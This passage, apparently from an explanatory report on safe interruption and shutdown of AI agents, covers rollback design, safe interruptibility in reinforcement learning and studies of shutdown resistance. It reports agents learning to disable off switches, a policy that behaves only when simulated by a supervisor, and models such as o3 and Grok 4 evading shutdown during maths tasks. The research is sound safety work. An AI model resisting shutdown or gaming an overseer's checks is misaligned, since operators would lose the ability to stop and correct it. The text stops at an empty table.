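That is likely to be true of an agent that can delete a company's records. But even then, over 90% of the sensitive detector's alarms would be false, and the staff who handle them may start to dismiss them without looking. *S* also depends on the safe state. It could be hundreds of dollars if every needless stop leaves a half-moved batch for someone to sort out, but may be close to zero if the job can pause cleanly between batches. A good safe state therefore lets the company use a much more sensitive detector and catch more real problems.

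These detectors have serious limits. A neural network can give a confident answer to an input that resembles nothing in its training, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Testing doesn't fully solve this, because testers can only try the unfamiliar inputs they think of. A model's performance may also decline gradually as inputs get stranger, with no obvious threshold for treating an input as too unfamiliar. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold they choose in that case, and to have a response ready for when detection fails.

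The problem is worse for language agents. Almost every email or web page they read is new in some way, and most of the novelty is harmless. A detector may flag a valid address because it is in Georgian script, yet miss an intruder's planted instruction that reads like an ordinary office memo. For now, a hard limit on what the agent can do is probably more dependable than a detector, because the limit works even when a strange input goes unrecognised.

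### Stopping the records job halfway

Suppose the employee's stop order arrives during batch 41 of 80, when the agent has copied 300 of that batch's 500 records. If the agent was writing the batch as a single database transaction, the new database discards those 300 records and returns to its state after batch 40. Database engineers call this all-or-nothing property atomicity.

But deleting the originals is a separate transaction in the old database. Engineers can join the two transactions with two-phase commit. A coordinating program checks whether each database is ready to make its changes permanent, and instructs them to proceed only if both confirm. A database that has confirmed must keep its changes ready and its records locked, so that other programs cannot change them, until it receives the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator fails before sending that decision, the records can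 stay locked until it recovers or an administrator intervenes. The agent should therefore not be the coordinator, because a category 0 stop at that point would lose no data but might freeze customers' accounts.

A simpler design is to delete nothing until the end. The old database stays complete and in use while the agent fills the new one, and the company switches over only after checking all 40,000 records. If the agent is stopped at any point during the job, the company can reach a safe state in one step by discarding the copy. This design needs some extra storage, and the company must carry over any changes that customers make during the job.

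Long jobs also need checkpoints, which are saved states from which work can resume. If the agent began scrambling addresses in batch 31, the latest checkpoint, saved after batch 40, contains the errors, and the company has to go back to the one saved after batch 30. It must therefore keep old checkpoints and be able to find the first bad batch. Customers may also have changed their details in the new database since then, and restoring the checkpoint would erase those changes unless the company can replay them.

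For changes that no transaction covers, the clean-up program relies on compensating actions. It can restore the old billing settings only if the software saved them before the agent edited them. Compensating actions may fail partway and need to be rerun, so running them twice should be harmless. Closing a firewall meets this requirement, but refunding a customer does not, because a second run would pay the customer again.

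If the agent has started sub-agents, stopping only the agent may leave them running with their own passwords. The stop therefore has to cover every process that belongs to the job, and it should begin by blocking new ones. Otherwise, a sub-agent could start another while the software is stopping the existing processes.

A rollback can't reverse a payment. Suppose the agent also refunds customers whom the old billing system overcharged, and it is stopped just after sending an $80 refund but before the bank has replied. The agent's history doesn't show whether the payment went through. If a replacement agent tries again, the customer may get $160. Developers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the bank can recognise and reject a repeat. Recovering a refund sent by mistake may still require the customer's cooperation. It is safer to let the agent only place refunds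 in a queue and have a separate program release them after checks.

The company can now list what should be true after a stop at 11.55 p.m.: the old database is in use, the firewall is closed, no locks or sub-agents remain, and the refund queue and midnight invoice run are on hold. The invoices will be late, but no one needs to work on the system overnight.

### Falling back to a weaker model or a person

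Often the work can't wait, so a company that loses its main model can switch to an older or smaller one that it trusts more, and give it fewer permissions. The company has to test this weaker model on the actual task beforehand and make sure there is enough computing capacity to run it. The model may also need different instructions. If both models come from the same provider, one outage may take down both. The fallback model should probably start with a fresh history, since an instruction that an intruder planted in the first model's history could mislead the second one too.

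Sometimes the fallback can be much simpler than a model, such as the hospital's queue of scans in order of arrival. Simple fallbacks do the job less well, but their behaviour is easier to predict.

A person is the traditional fallback, and Level 3 cars depend on one. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, some Level 3 features can reach a minimal risk condition on their own when the road has a clear shoulder, but they can't guarantee it everywhere, so the driver has to be ready to take over. Poretschkin and colleagues likewise require that users who may have to take control know this and have instructions on how to act.

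Instructions don't solve the problem of volume. If an agent answers 5,000 customer messages a day and a person can answer 100, fully replacing the agent would take 50 people on standby, and few companies would pay for that. A realistic plan has a few people answer the urgent messages while the other messages wait. People who rarely do a task also get worse at it, so the plan needs practice runs.

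### How well models cope with interruptions

A controlled stop is easier if the operator can redirect the agent midway. Two studies have tested how well models cope with roughly this kind of interruption, but not how willing they are to be stopped, which Biyani and colleagues tested.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents during 165 tasks on shopping, mapping, forum, coding and content-management sites. They rewrote each task so that the user's first request was incomplete, wrong or too detailed. Then, 60% of the way through each run, they inserted a message that added to the request, corrected it or withdrew part of it. None of the messages told the agent to stop.

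When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 44% and Haiku 4.5 38%. Three open-weight models completed 30% or less. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. The interruption mainly led the models to write more text rather than take more actions. Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens (words or pieces of words) per task on average, and Opus about 140 more. Haiku's increase was largest, at about 2,600 tokens, on tasks that it failed with or without the new message.

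These low success rates don't measure how much harm the interruption did. In the comparison runs, the agents received only the original faulty request, so they had little chance of satisfying the final one. Opus satisfied the final request in 22 of the 165 tasks without the added requirement and in 91 with it. The results also don't separate trouble with interruptions from ordinary trouble with websites. The clearest evidence of harm is that, with the added requirement, each model failed between one and five of the tasks it had completed without it. The models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

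Zou and colleagues describe one failure that is more informative than the averages. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The failing agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the website's form, so its answer is for the wrong journey. The successful agent edits the form and recalculates. An agent on the records job could similarly agree to close the firewall while an earlier command to keep it open was still in effect, which is another reason to check the firewall itself rather than the agent's report.

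In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted open-weight reasoning models as they worked on mathematics and programming problems. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and the interruptions came after the models had written 10% to 90% of their normal reasoning. The researchers either closed the reasoning and forced an answer, asked the model to hurry, or corrected the problem. Each type of interruption produced a characteristic failure. The names they gave these failures sound like emotions but describe patterns in the output.

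When Wu and colleagues forced models to answer early, accuracy was generally lower the earlier they cut in. On harder problems, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments, and the answer grew to as much as ten times its usual length. The researchers call this leakage. The software had closed the reasoning itself and gave the models no order to refuse, so leakage is not disobedience. Because leakage lengthens the answer, cutting a model's reasoning short may not save an operator the expected time.

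When asked to hurry, a model sometimes abandoned its reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, a failure labelled "panic". Accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%, and panic reportedly accounted for up to 80% of the loss. Telling an agent to wrap up quickly is risky because a rushed answer can look just like a finished one.

Corrections reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. When corrections came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the resulting errors were due to what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the correction was right and went on solving the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified the correction came from the user, fixed this on two easier sets of mathematics questions but helped less on competition mathematics and programming.

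The sentence worked even though the model hadn't verified anything. The correction was always genuine in these experiments, so the model was always right to believe it. An agent that reads other people's files and emails can't assume this, and an intruder who inserted the same sentence might redirect it just as easily. A check outside the model to confirm who sent the order would let the operator redirect the agent without making it more likely to obey an intruder.

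## Safe interruptibility in reinforcement learning

Checking who sent an order helps an agent respond correctly to a single interruption. An operator who repeatedly interrupts an agent that is still learning creates a different problem, because each interruption changes the data the agent learns from.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside. Suppose a completed outdoor trip earns 10, the same time spent sorting indoors earns 6, and a trip cut short earns 0. Without interruptions, the robot should work outdoors. When half the trips are cut short, outdoor work earns an average of only 5, so the robot learns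 to stay inside.

The robot has correctly learned that outdoor trips earn less when people keep ending them. But the shutdowns were a precaution, not part of the job, and the company still wants its boxes brought in. The same arithmetic can also favour blocking the off switch, which is worse than staying indoors. If the robot could do this by giving up 1 unit of reward, every outdoor trip would earn 9.

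### Overriding the agent's actions

Orseau and Armstrong's solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", instead of its own policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions). The training data then look as if the agent had chosen to stop.

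A trigger, I(s), gives the probability that situation s calls for an interruption. A second number, θ, is the probability that the agent obeys when the trigger fires. If π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, the probability that the agent takes action a is:

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

The parameter θ is part of the agent's design. It is the probability that a button press takes effect, not how often someone presses the button.

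The interruption button sometimes has to do nothing so that a learning agent can explore. Suppose the trigger fires every time a robot enters the loading bay. If the robot always obeys, it never tries any action there except stopping, so it never learns what else it could do. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 and let it rise towards 1.

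The probability θ that the button takes effect has to rise slowly. Agents like this robot usually explore by taking a random action with some probability ε, which shrinks over time. To try something new in the bay, the robot has to explore when the button has no effect, and the chance of this is proportional to ε(1 − θ). One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets ε to c/√n and 1 − θ to c′/√n after n visits to a state, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. The product is then cc′/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the robot tries every action in the bay infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, the product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the robot might stop exploring too soon.

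With c′ = 1, the robot obeys 90% of button presses after 100 visits to the bay and 99% after 10,000. Another schedule, based on the total number of steps t, sets θ to 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps, which is too many for an emergency stop. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that raising θ faster may work in practice. The robot in the rain could obey every time, because it can explore on the half of its trips that are dry.

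### What the definition asks for

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, there is some schedule with θ rising to 1 under which the agent's own policy converges to the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Let V be the agent's expected future reward if it follows its learned policy without further interruption, and let V* be the highest expected future reward under any policy from the same point. The definition requires V* − V to shrink to zero. Both values are calculated from the point the interrupted agent has reached, so rewards it lost during past interruptions don't count against it.

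Safe interruptibility doesn't require the agent to protect its off switch. If a safely interruptible robot's shortest route crosses a panel that disables the switch, the robot will walk over the panel.

Safe interruptibility also doesn't require the agent to prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an operator who interrupts an agent every night at 2 a.m. The agent should arrange its work so that the interruption does little damage, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption were coming. They suggest that preparing for scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. In the records job, such an agent might open the firewall and begin a new batch one minute before a scheduled stop. Learning without bias therefore doesn't provide a safe state, and may make one harder to reach.

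### One rainy trip under two learning rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

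Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α controls how far each estimate moves, and the discount factor γ controls how much later rewards count. The rules differ only in the last term, where Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state and Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent actually takes there.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1, and the robot has so far made only dry trips. Its value estimates are 10 for going out, 10 for carrying a box when outside, and 0 for stopping outside. Then it goes out in the rain and the operator stops it.

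| Step | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| The robot goes out and earns 0 | Going out: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 10) = 10 | Going out: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 9 |
| The override stops it outside and it earns 0 | Stopping stays at 0, carrying at 10 | Stopping stays at 0, carrying at 10 |

In the first row, Q-learning looks up the value of carrying a box, the best action available outside, while Sarsa looks up the value of stopping, the action the robot took. In the second row, both correctly record that stopping earns nothing, and neither changes its estimate for carrying. Over many trips, half of them rainy, Sarsa's estimate for going out settles around 5, and the Sarsa robot stays indoors. The Q-learning robot's estimate remains at 10, so it keeps going out, and the operator can still stop it.

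Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They fixed this with Safe Sarsa, which draws a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action that the override imposed. On the rainy trip, the robot's own policy would almost always have chosen to carry a box, so the estimate for going out stays close to 10.

The proofs assume a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes permanent damage, including to the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result without the second assumption, for an idealised agent that learns to act almost optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but its plans leave interruptions out, so it doesn't resist them. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a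 sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced a test of safe interruptibility in 2017. An agent on a small grid has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. Each step loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

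*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reuses the grid and reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12. An agent on the direct route scores 42 if nothing interrupts it and −100 if it gets stuck, for an average of −29. Pressing the button guarantees 38, so the reward strongly favours the button. However, a hidden safety score counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route is better by 4 points.

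Two neural-network agents trained for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards higher reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions and did not press the button, as the theorem predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on a small change to its code. When the agent chose "left" and the interruption changed this to "up", the learning rule had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that moving left from that cell often leads nowhere, which would have given it an incentive to avoid the cell. An engineer who logs the action the agent chose, rather than the one executed after the override, could lose the theorem's guarantee without noticing.

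Riedl and Harrison (2017) show in *Enter the Matrix* what can happen when interruptions affect learning in this way. In their grid world, a simulated person occasionally pressed a button that sent a Q-learning agent away from the cell where it earned its reward. The agent learned by trial and error to disable the button. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers interruptions that the learner records as changed actions. If the learner observes only that it has been moved, the interruption is part of its environment.

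To solve this, Riedl and Harrison fed the agent simulated sensor data during an interruption, so that it kept collecting reward in the simulation while a person controlled its body. The agent no longer disabled the button, but this depended on how they returned it to reality. When they returned control at once, the agent lost reward on its way back, and in one layout it disabled the button every time. The method also works only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world, which is much easier to arrange in a grid world than in a warehouse.

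Researchers first attributed the difference between the algorithms to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa being on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't predict the result, because a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa is on-policy but doesn't interfere with the off switch. They argue that the result depends on the objective the algorithm satisfies in the long run. An algorithm that only looks for the policy with the highest total reward will take interruptions into account, because they lower the total.

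Langlois and Everitt tested evolution strategies, a method that tries out variations of a policy and favours those that score well. It learned to disable the off switch, as did ordinary Sarsa. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent before each real run, and aborted the real run if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies arrived at a policy that did the task as intended in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real run. Q-learning exploited the flaw in simulation too, so the supervisor kept aborting its real runs. The Q-learning agent received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it preferable because it made the flaw obvious.

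Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky, which earns a small bonus but makes its later actions mostly random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it treated the random actions as overrides and ignored them, while the evolution strategies and ordinary Sarsa agents avoided it. A robot that ignores interruptions might also ignore the risk of damaging its own motors. Designers can sometimes avoid this by recording the damage as part of the environment and the operator's interruptions as overrides, but they have to decide in advance which events count as overrides.

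### When several agents learn together

El Mhamdi and colleagues use two self-driving cars to show why the single-agent result doesn't carry over to groups. Adam's car is in front of Bob's on a road too narrow for overtaking, and both cars learn to travel fast while keeping a safe distance. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore earns more reward by tailgating, despite a small penalty for being too close. It learns this from the interruptions of Adam's car, although Bob never interrupts his own. Adam's brake still works, but if he needs it on a snowy bend, he may be too afraid of a collision to use it.

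Orseau and Armstrong's definition is hard to apply here because each car's best behaviour depends on what the other does, and both are learning. The cars may never converge on a best behaviour, in which case there is nothing to compare the result with.

Dynamic safe interruptibility, El Mhamdi and colleagues' alternative, looks at each learning step instead of the final result. It first requires the agents to keep trying every combination of actions in every state as θ rises to 1. It then requires that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given experience:

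P(Q_new | Q_old, s, a, θ) = P(Q_new | Q_old, s, a)

Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of any particular update must not depend on how likely the agents are to obey an interruption.

Q-learning agents meet this condition if they can see each other's actions and explore enough, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. If an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first finds that 0 rarely earns a point and lowers its estimate of 0's value, although the rules of the game haven't changed. El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every agent when any of them has been interrupted and deleting those steps from the training data.

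Deleting the data from interrupted steps is safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turned out. Suppose the warehouse staff interrupt the robot only after it has driven into a flooded yard, and the software deletes those steps. The remaining data contain no floods, so the robot learns that the yard is always dry. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because their interruptions change the agents' actions before the outcome is known.

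The guarantee for multiple agents is also weaker than the one for a single agent. Interruptions can still make the agents visit some states more often, which may lead them to settle into one stable pattern of behaviour rather than another. Exploration is also slower, because the agents have to try combinations of actions. For m agents, one of the schedules sets θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption, to 1 − c′/n^(1/m) after n visits to a state. With ten agents and c′ = 1, each agent would obey only about 60% of interruptions after 10,000 visits.

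### Why the result doesn't cover language models

*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning methods developers most commonly use on language models after initial training are policy-gradient methods. Like A2C, these adjust the policy directly. They don't use Q-learning's "best available action" term, which kept the rainy trip from lowering the robot's estimate.

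GRPO, a policy-gradient method, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the records job. The operator interrupts two of them, which score 0, and the other two finish and score 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes the behaviour in the interrupted attempts less likely and the behaviour in the finished ones more likely. If one attempt finished because it had disabled the monitor, training also reinforces disabling the monitor. Policy-gradient methods probably respond to interruptions much as evolution strategies did, since they also aim for higher total reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers can easily make all such methods safely interruptible.

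Developers already interrupt language models during training when an answer exceeds a length limit. By default, the training system in *DAPO* (2025) gave these answers a low score, which could punish sound reasoning for being long. Leaving them out of the update made training more stable. This resembles El Mhamdi and colleagues' deletion of interrupted steps but lacks their safeguard, because the limit removes only long answers.

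Leaving out data can also hinder learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers reached the limit. Excluding them discarded most of the data, and learning stalled until the developers raised the limit. An operator who often interrupts an agent during training could have the same problem.

A direct test for language models would be to train one copy of a model with interruptions and another without, then compare how often each disables its off switch. Recent gridworld studies haven't done this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the off-switch grid without training them on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score, about 41, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked into it. GPT-4.1-mini scored about −46 in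 episodes of at most 50 steps, so it rarely reached the goal, and its score is almost no evidence of how it treats an off switch. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO, but on four other grids.

Gallego's experiment shows more clearly why a theorem about learning may not be enough. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a description of the grid and an instruction to reach the target efficiently, with no memory of earlier episodes. In the uninterrupted episodes that Gallego scored, it typically took the longer route over the button. It can't have learned this from interruptions during the experiment, so it presumably worked out from the description that the button would help. Safe interruptibility removes a bias that past interruptions introduce into learning, but it doesn't limit an agent that can read about its off switch and plan around it before anyone has used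 it.

In another condition, Gallego warned the model after each episode in which it had taken a dangerous step, without explaining why. Claude wrote itself a rule to avoid the button and then took the direct route. Its weights never changed, and the warnings specifically marked button presses. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can infer a prohibition from very little feedback, but it does not show that Claude had become indifferent to interruption. Results for Gemini 3 Flash were too erratic to show much.

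Other researchers are trying to change what agents aim for. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) added a second kind of interruption to the off-switch grid. The agent should accept interruptions through an approved channel but may disable others. Standard methods failed this test, but giving agents a modified goal worked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes another approach, which trains agents to be neutral about how long an episode lasts.

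*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses interruptibility in the broader sense, in which the agent must be unable to prevent a stop, and adds that operators must be able to reverse the agent's actions. A Q-learning robot that can reach its off switch could still meet the 2016 definition, because it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. For agents that can plan ways to avoid being switched off, the consensus recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges.

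## Whether AI systems resist being stopped: arguments and experiments

A shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop matters most if agents would otherwise interfere with shutdown. Philosophers have argued for years that most capable agents would, and since 2025 experimenters have reported models that keep working after being ordered to shut down.

A model that does not stop when ordered to may be putting its task first. It may also have misread the order or doubted that it came from the operator, or it may be acting to keep itself running regardless of the task. These explanations call for different remedies. The best-known argument about shutdown is mostly about the task, though it is often retold as a prediction of a survival instinct.

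### Why most goals seem to favour staying on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. This is the idea of instrumental convergence, and staying in operation is a standard example. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad, also a philosopher, sets out the argument from this idea to shutdown avoidance in three steps:

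1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to act to keep themselves running.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid being shut down.

The records agent fits easily. If its only goal is to move 40,000 records, a shutdown at record 20,000 leaves the goal unmet. The agent needs no fear of being switched off to work that out. (A theorem by Elliott Thornley reaches a similar conclusion for agents whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions.)

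Thorstad objects to the move from step 1 to step 2 because an agent may have several goals, including doing what people want. Suppose the records agent gives finishing the job a weight of 10 and obeying a stop order a weight of 30. Staying on still helps it finish, so step 1 is true, but the agent stops. We can't work out an agent's actual weights from the argument.

Defenders of the argument can reply that obedience has to outweigh the task every time. The agent that gives obedience a weight of 30 will resist being stopped during a job with a weight of 100, and developers train agents to finish longer and more valuable jobs. A goal of doing what people want does not guarantee that the agent will stop either, because it might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the company would want the firewall closed first. A rule that stop orders outrank every task would avoid the weighing, but training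 would have to instil that rule reliably.

Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, which people use to argue that AI threatens human survival. The claim is that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Step 3 doesn't establish this. A catastrophe would frustrate many goals, such as serving customers, so the same reasoning that favours staying on in ordinary cases can favour shutting down in that one. Thorstad argues that to reach the stronger claim, one would have to assume that agents place no value on human welfare, or that their other goals often outweigh it.

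This works only if the agent expects the catastrophe. The agent that scrambles addresses has no record that anything is wrong, and an agent doing something far worse might not either. Thorstad's partial answer is that an urgent stop order is itself evidence of danger, so a sensible agent should revise its beliefs when it gets one. How far it revises them depends on how much it trusts the operator's judgement over its own. Even if the argument goes no further than step 3, a company with half its customers in the wrong database still has a problem.

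### Counting the goals that training leaves open

Bostrom's argument ranges over possible goals, but developers shape an agent's goal through training rather than picking it at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that, under certain assumptions, the argument still holds after training.

Training may not determine which goal an agent learns. Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which experimenters rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the rewards equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

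Krakovna and Kramar treat a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state the agent can be in. The training-compatible set is their name for the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training, so any rewards for those states are compatible with its training.

The proof works by swapping rewards. An agent receives the reward for being off only once, whereas an agent that stays on can return to some states and collect their rewards repeatedly. For example, suppose a goal gives 50 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for three states in which the agent can remain indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, remaining in the best of these states is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, which adds up to 30. Shutdown is worth 50, so the agent accepts it. If the 50 and the 3 are swapped,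 shutdown is worth 3 and remaining in the best state is worth 500, so the agent avoids shutdown. Swapping the 50 with the 2 or the 1 has the same effect.

So for this goal that accepts shutdown, three others avoid it, all equally compatible with training. With *n* states that the agent can keep revisiting, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine such states.

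To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely these are to hold. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that later rewards count for almost as much as earlier ones, and that no reward is negative. If running carried a penalty, the agent could get more reward by being off. Finally, they assume that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training, which makes the new situation drastically different from training.

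Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible because neural networks learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and these carry over to new cases. If training had no effect on behaviour in unvisited states, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to leave it. Thorstad argues that an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour an unfamiliar one too.

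The result depends heavily on how likely training makes each goal. If training makes each shutdown-accepting goal *w* times as likely as each of its rivals, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is at most *w*/(*w* + *n*), where *n* is the number of states to revisit. With nine such states, the chance is at most 50% when *w* is 9, and it can reach 99% only when *w* is at least 891. Thorstad is in effect arguing that *w* is large, and the theorem can't rule that out because it assumes that *w* is 1.

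However, an agent can learn general features without learning the right ones, as the CoinRun agent did when it carried the wrong rule into new levels. If every stop order in training is polite and well timed, an agent might learn to stop only when stopping is convenient. Thorstad accepts that more experience of shutdown requests in training could improve safety, and denies only that the theorem shows it.

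### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

How large *w* is for real models is an empirical question. According to Thorstad, the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far is a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

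OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when no instruction told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

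*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that models in Schlatter's study were consistently more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. This is text that the software gives the model before the user's first message, and it is supposed to carry more authority. The result is awkward for operators, who usually put standing rules there and would naturally do the same with a rule about stopping. It may also explain why *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites resistance rates of up to 97% for models explicitly told to allow shutdown, well above the 72% for Grok 4 with the instruction in the user's message.

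Thorstad accepts that the study shows some models resisting shutdown in some situations, but he denies that we can learn much from it about catastrophes. The models were solving maths problems, and carrying on harmed nobody. This was also a single study of a single task, and once the instructions mentioned shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4.

The objection about a single task has weakened because later studies found models that failed to stop during programming and server work. The objection about low stakes is harder to answer. A more valuable task might produce more resistance, since these models had only a few more answers to gain. But a model might also take a stop order more seriously when lives depend on it. Nobody can run the experiment with catastrophic stakes, so evidence about that case will always be indirect.

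### What clearer instructions changed

Thorstad also draws on a re-analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind. They built their own version of the maths test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times under each condition. Their measure was stricter than Schlatter's. They counted a model as compliant only if, after the warning, it immediately ran the command that would shut it down, so a model that first tried to save its answers was non-compliant.

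| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown order comes after the task is finished | 100% |

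OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clarified instructions, 500 for each version. Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with one.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority. The last row of the table supports this conclusion, because a model that acted to stay on for its own sake would have no more reason to comply once the maths was done.

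The evidence against self-preservation is weaker than the two rows above suggest. The experimenters told Gemini about its replacement only in combination with the clarified instructions, which had already brought compliance to 100%, so a slight tendency towards self-preservation would not have shown. Adding the threat to the original instructions would have been more informative, because compliance under those was 7% and could have fallen further. Even a perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

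The clarified message also both set the priority and explained how to comply, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The effect depended on the wording, too. Schlatter's team had written its own clarified instructions, which worked less well than DeepMind's even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their own version of the test. An operator who writes "always allow shutdown" can't easily tell whether that is the more or the less effective kind of instruction.

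This seems closer to an illustration of the argument from instrumental convergence than a refutation of it. Models often avoided shutdown when their task was unfinished, but not when it was finished. The re-analysis adds that a clear instruction can outweigh this tendency in current models. That is reassuring if the operator can foresee the conflict and write the instruction, but less so if training has given the model a goal that no one put in the prompt.

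### A halt order in the middle of a job

In the maths test, the models read a warning about a future shutdown. Munirathinam tested an order to stop immediately, which is closer to the records job. An agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a halt order telling it to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to the operator.

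In half of these runs, the halt arrived at the end of the tool output from the agent's own command, and in the other half as a message in the conversation.

| Where the halt appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
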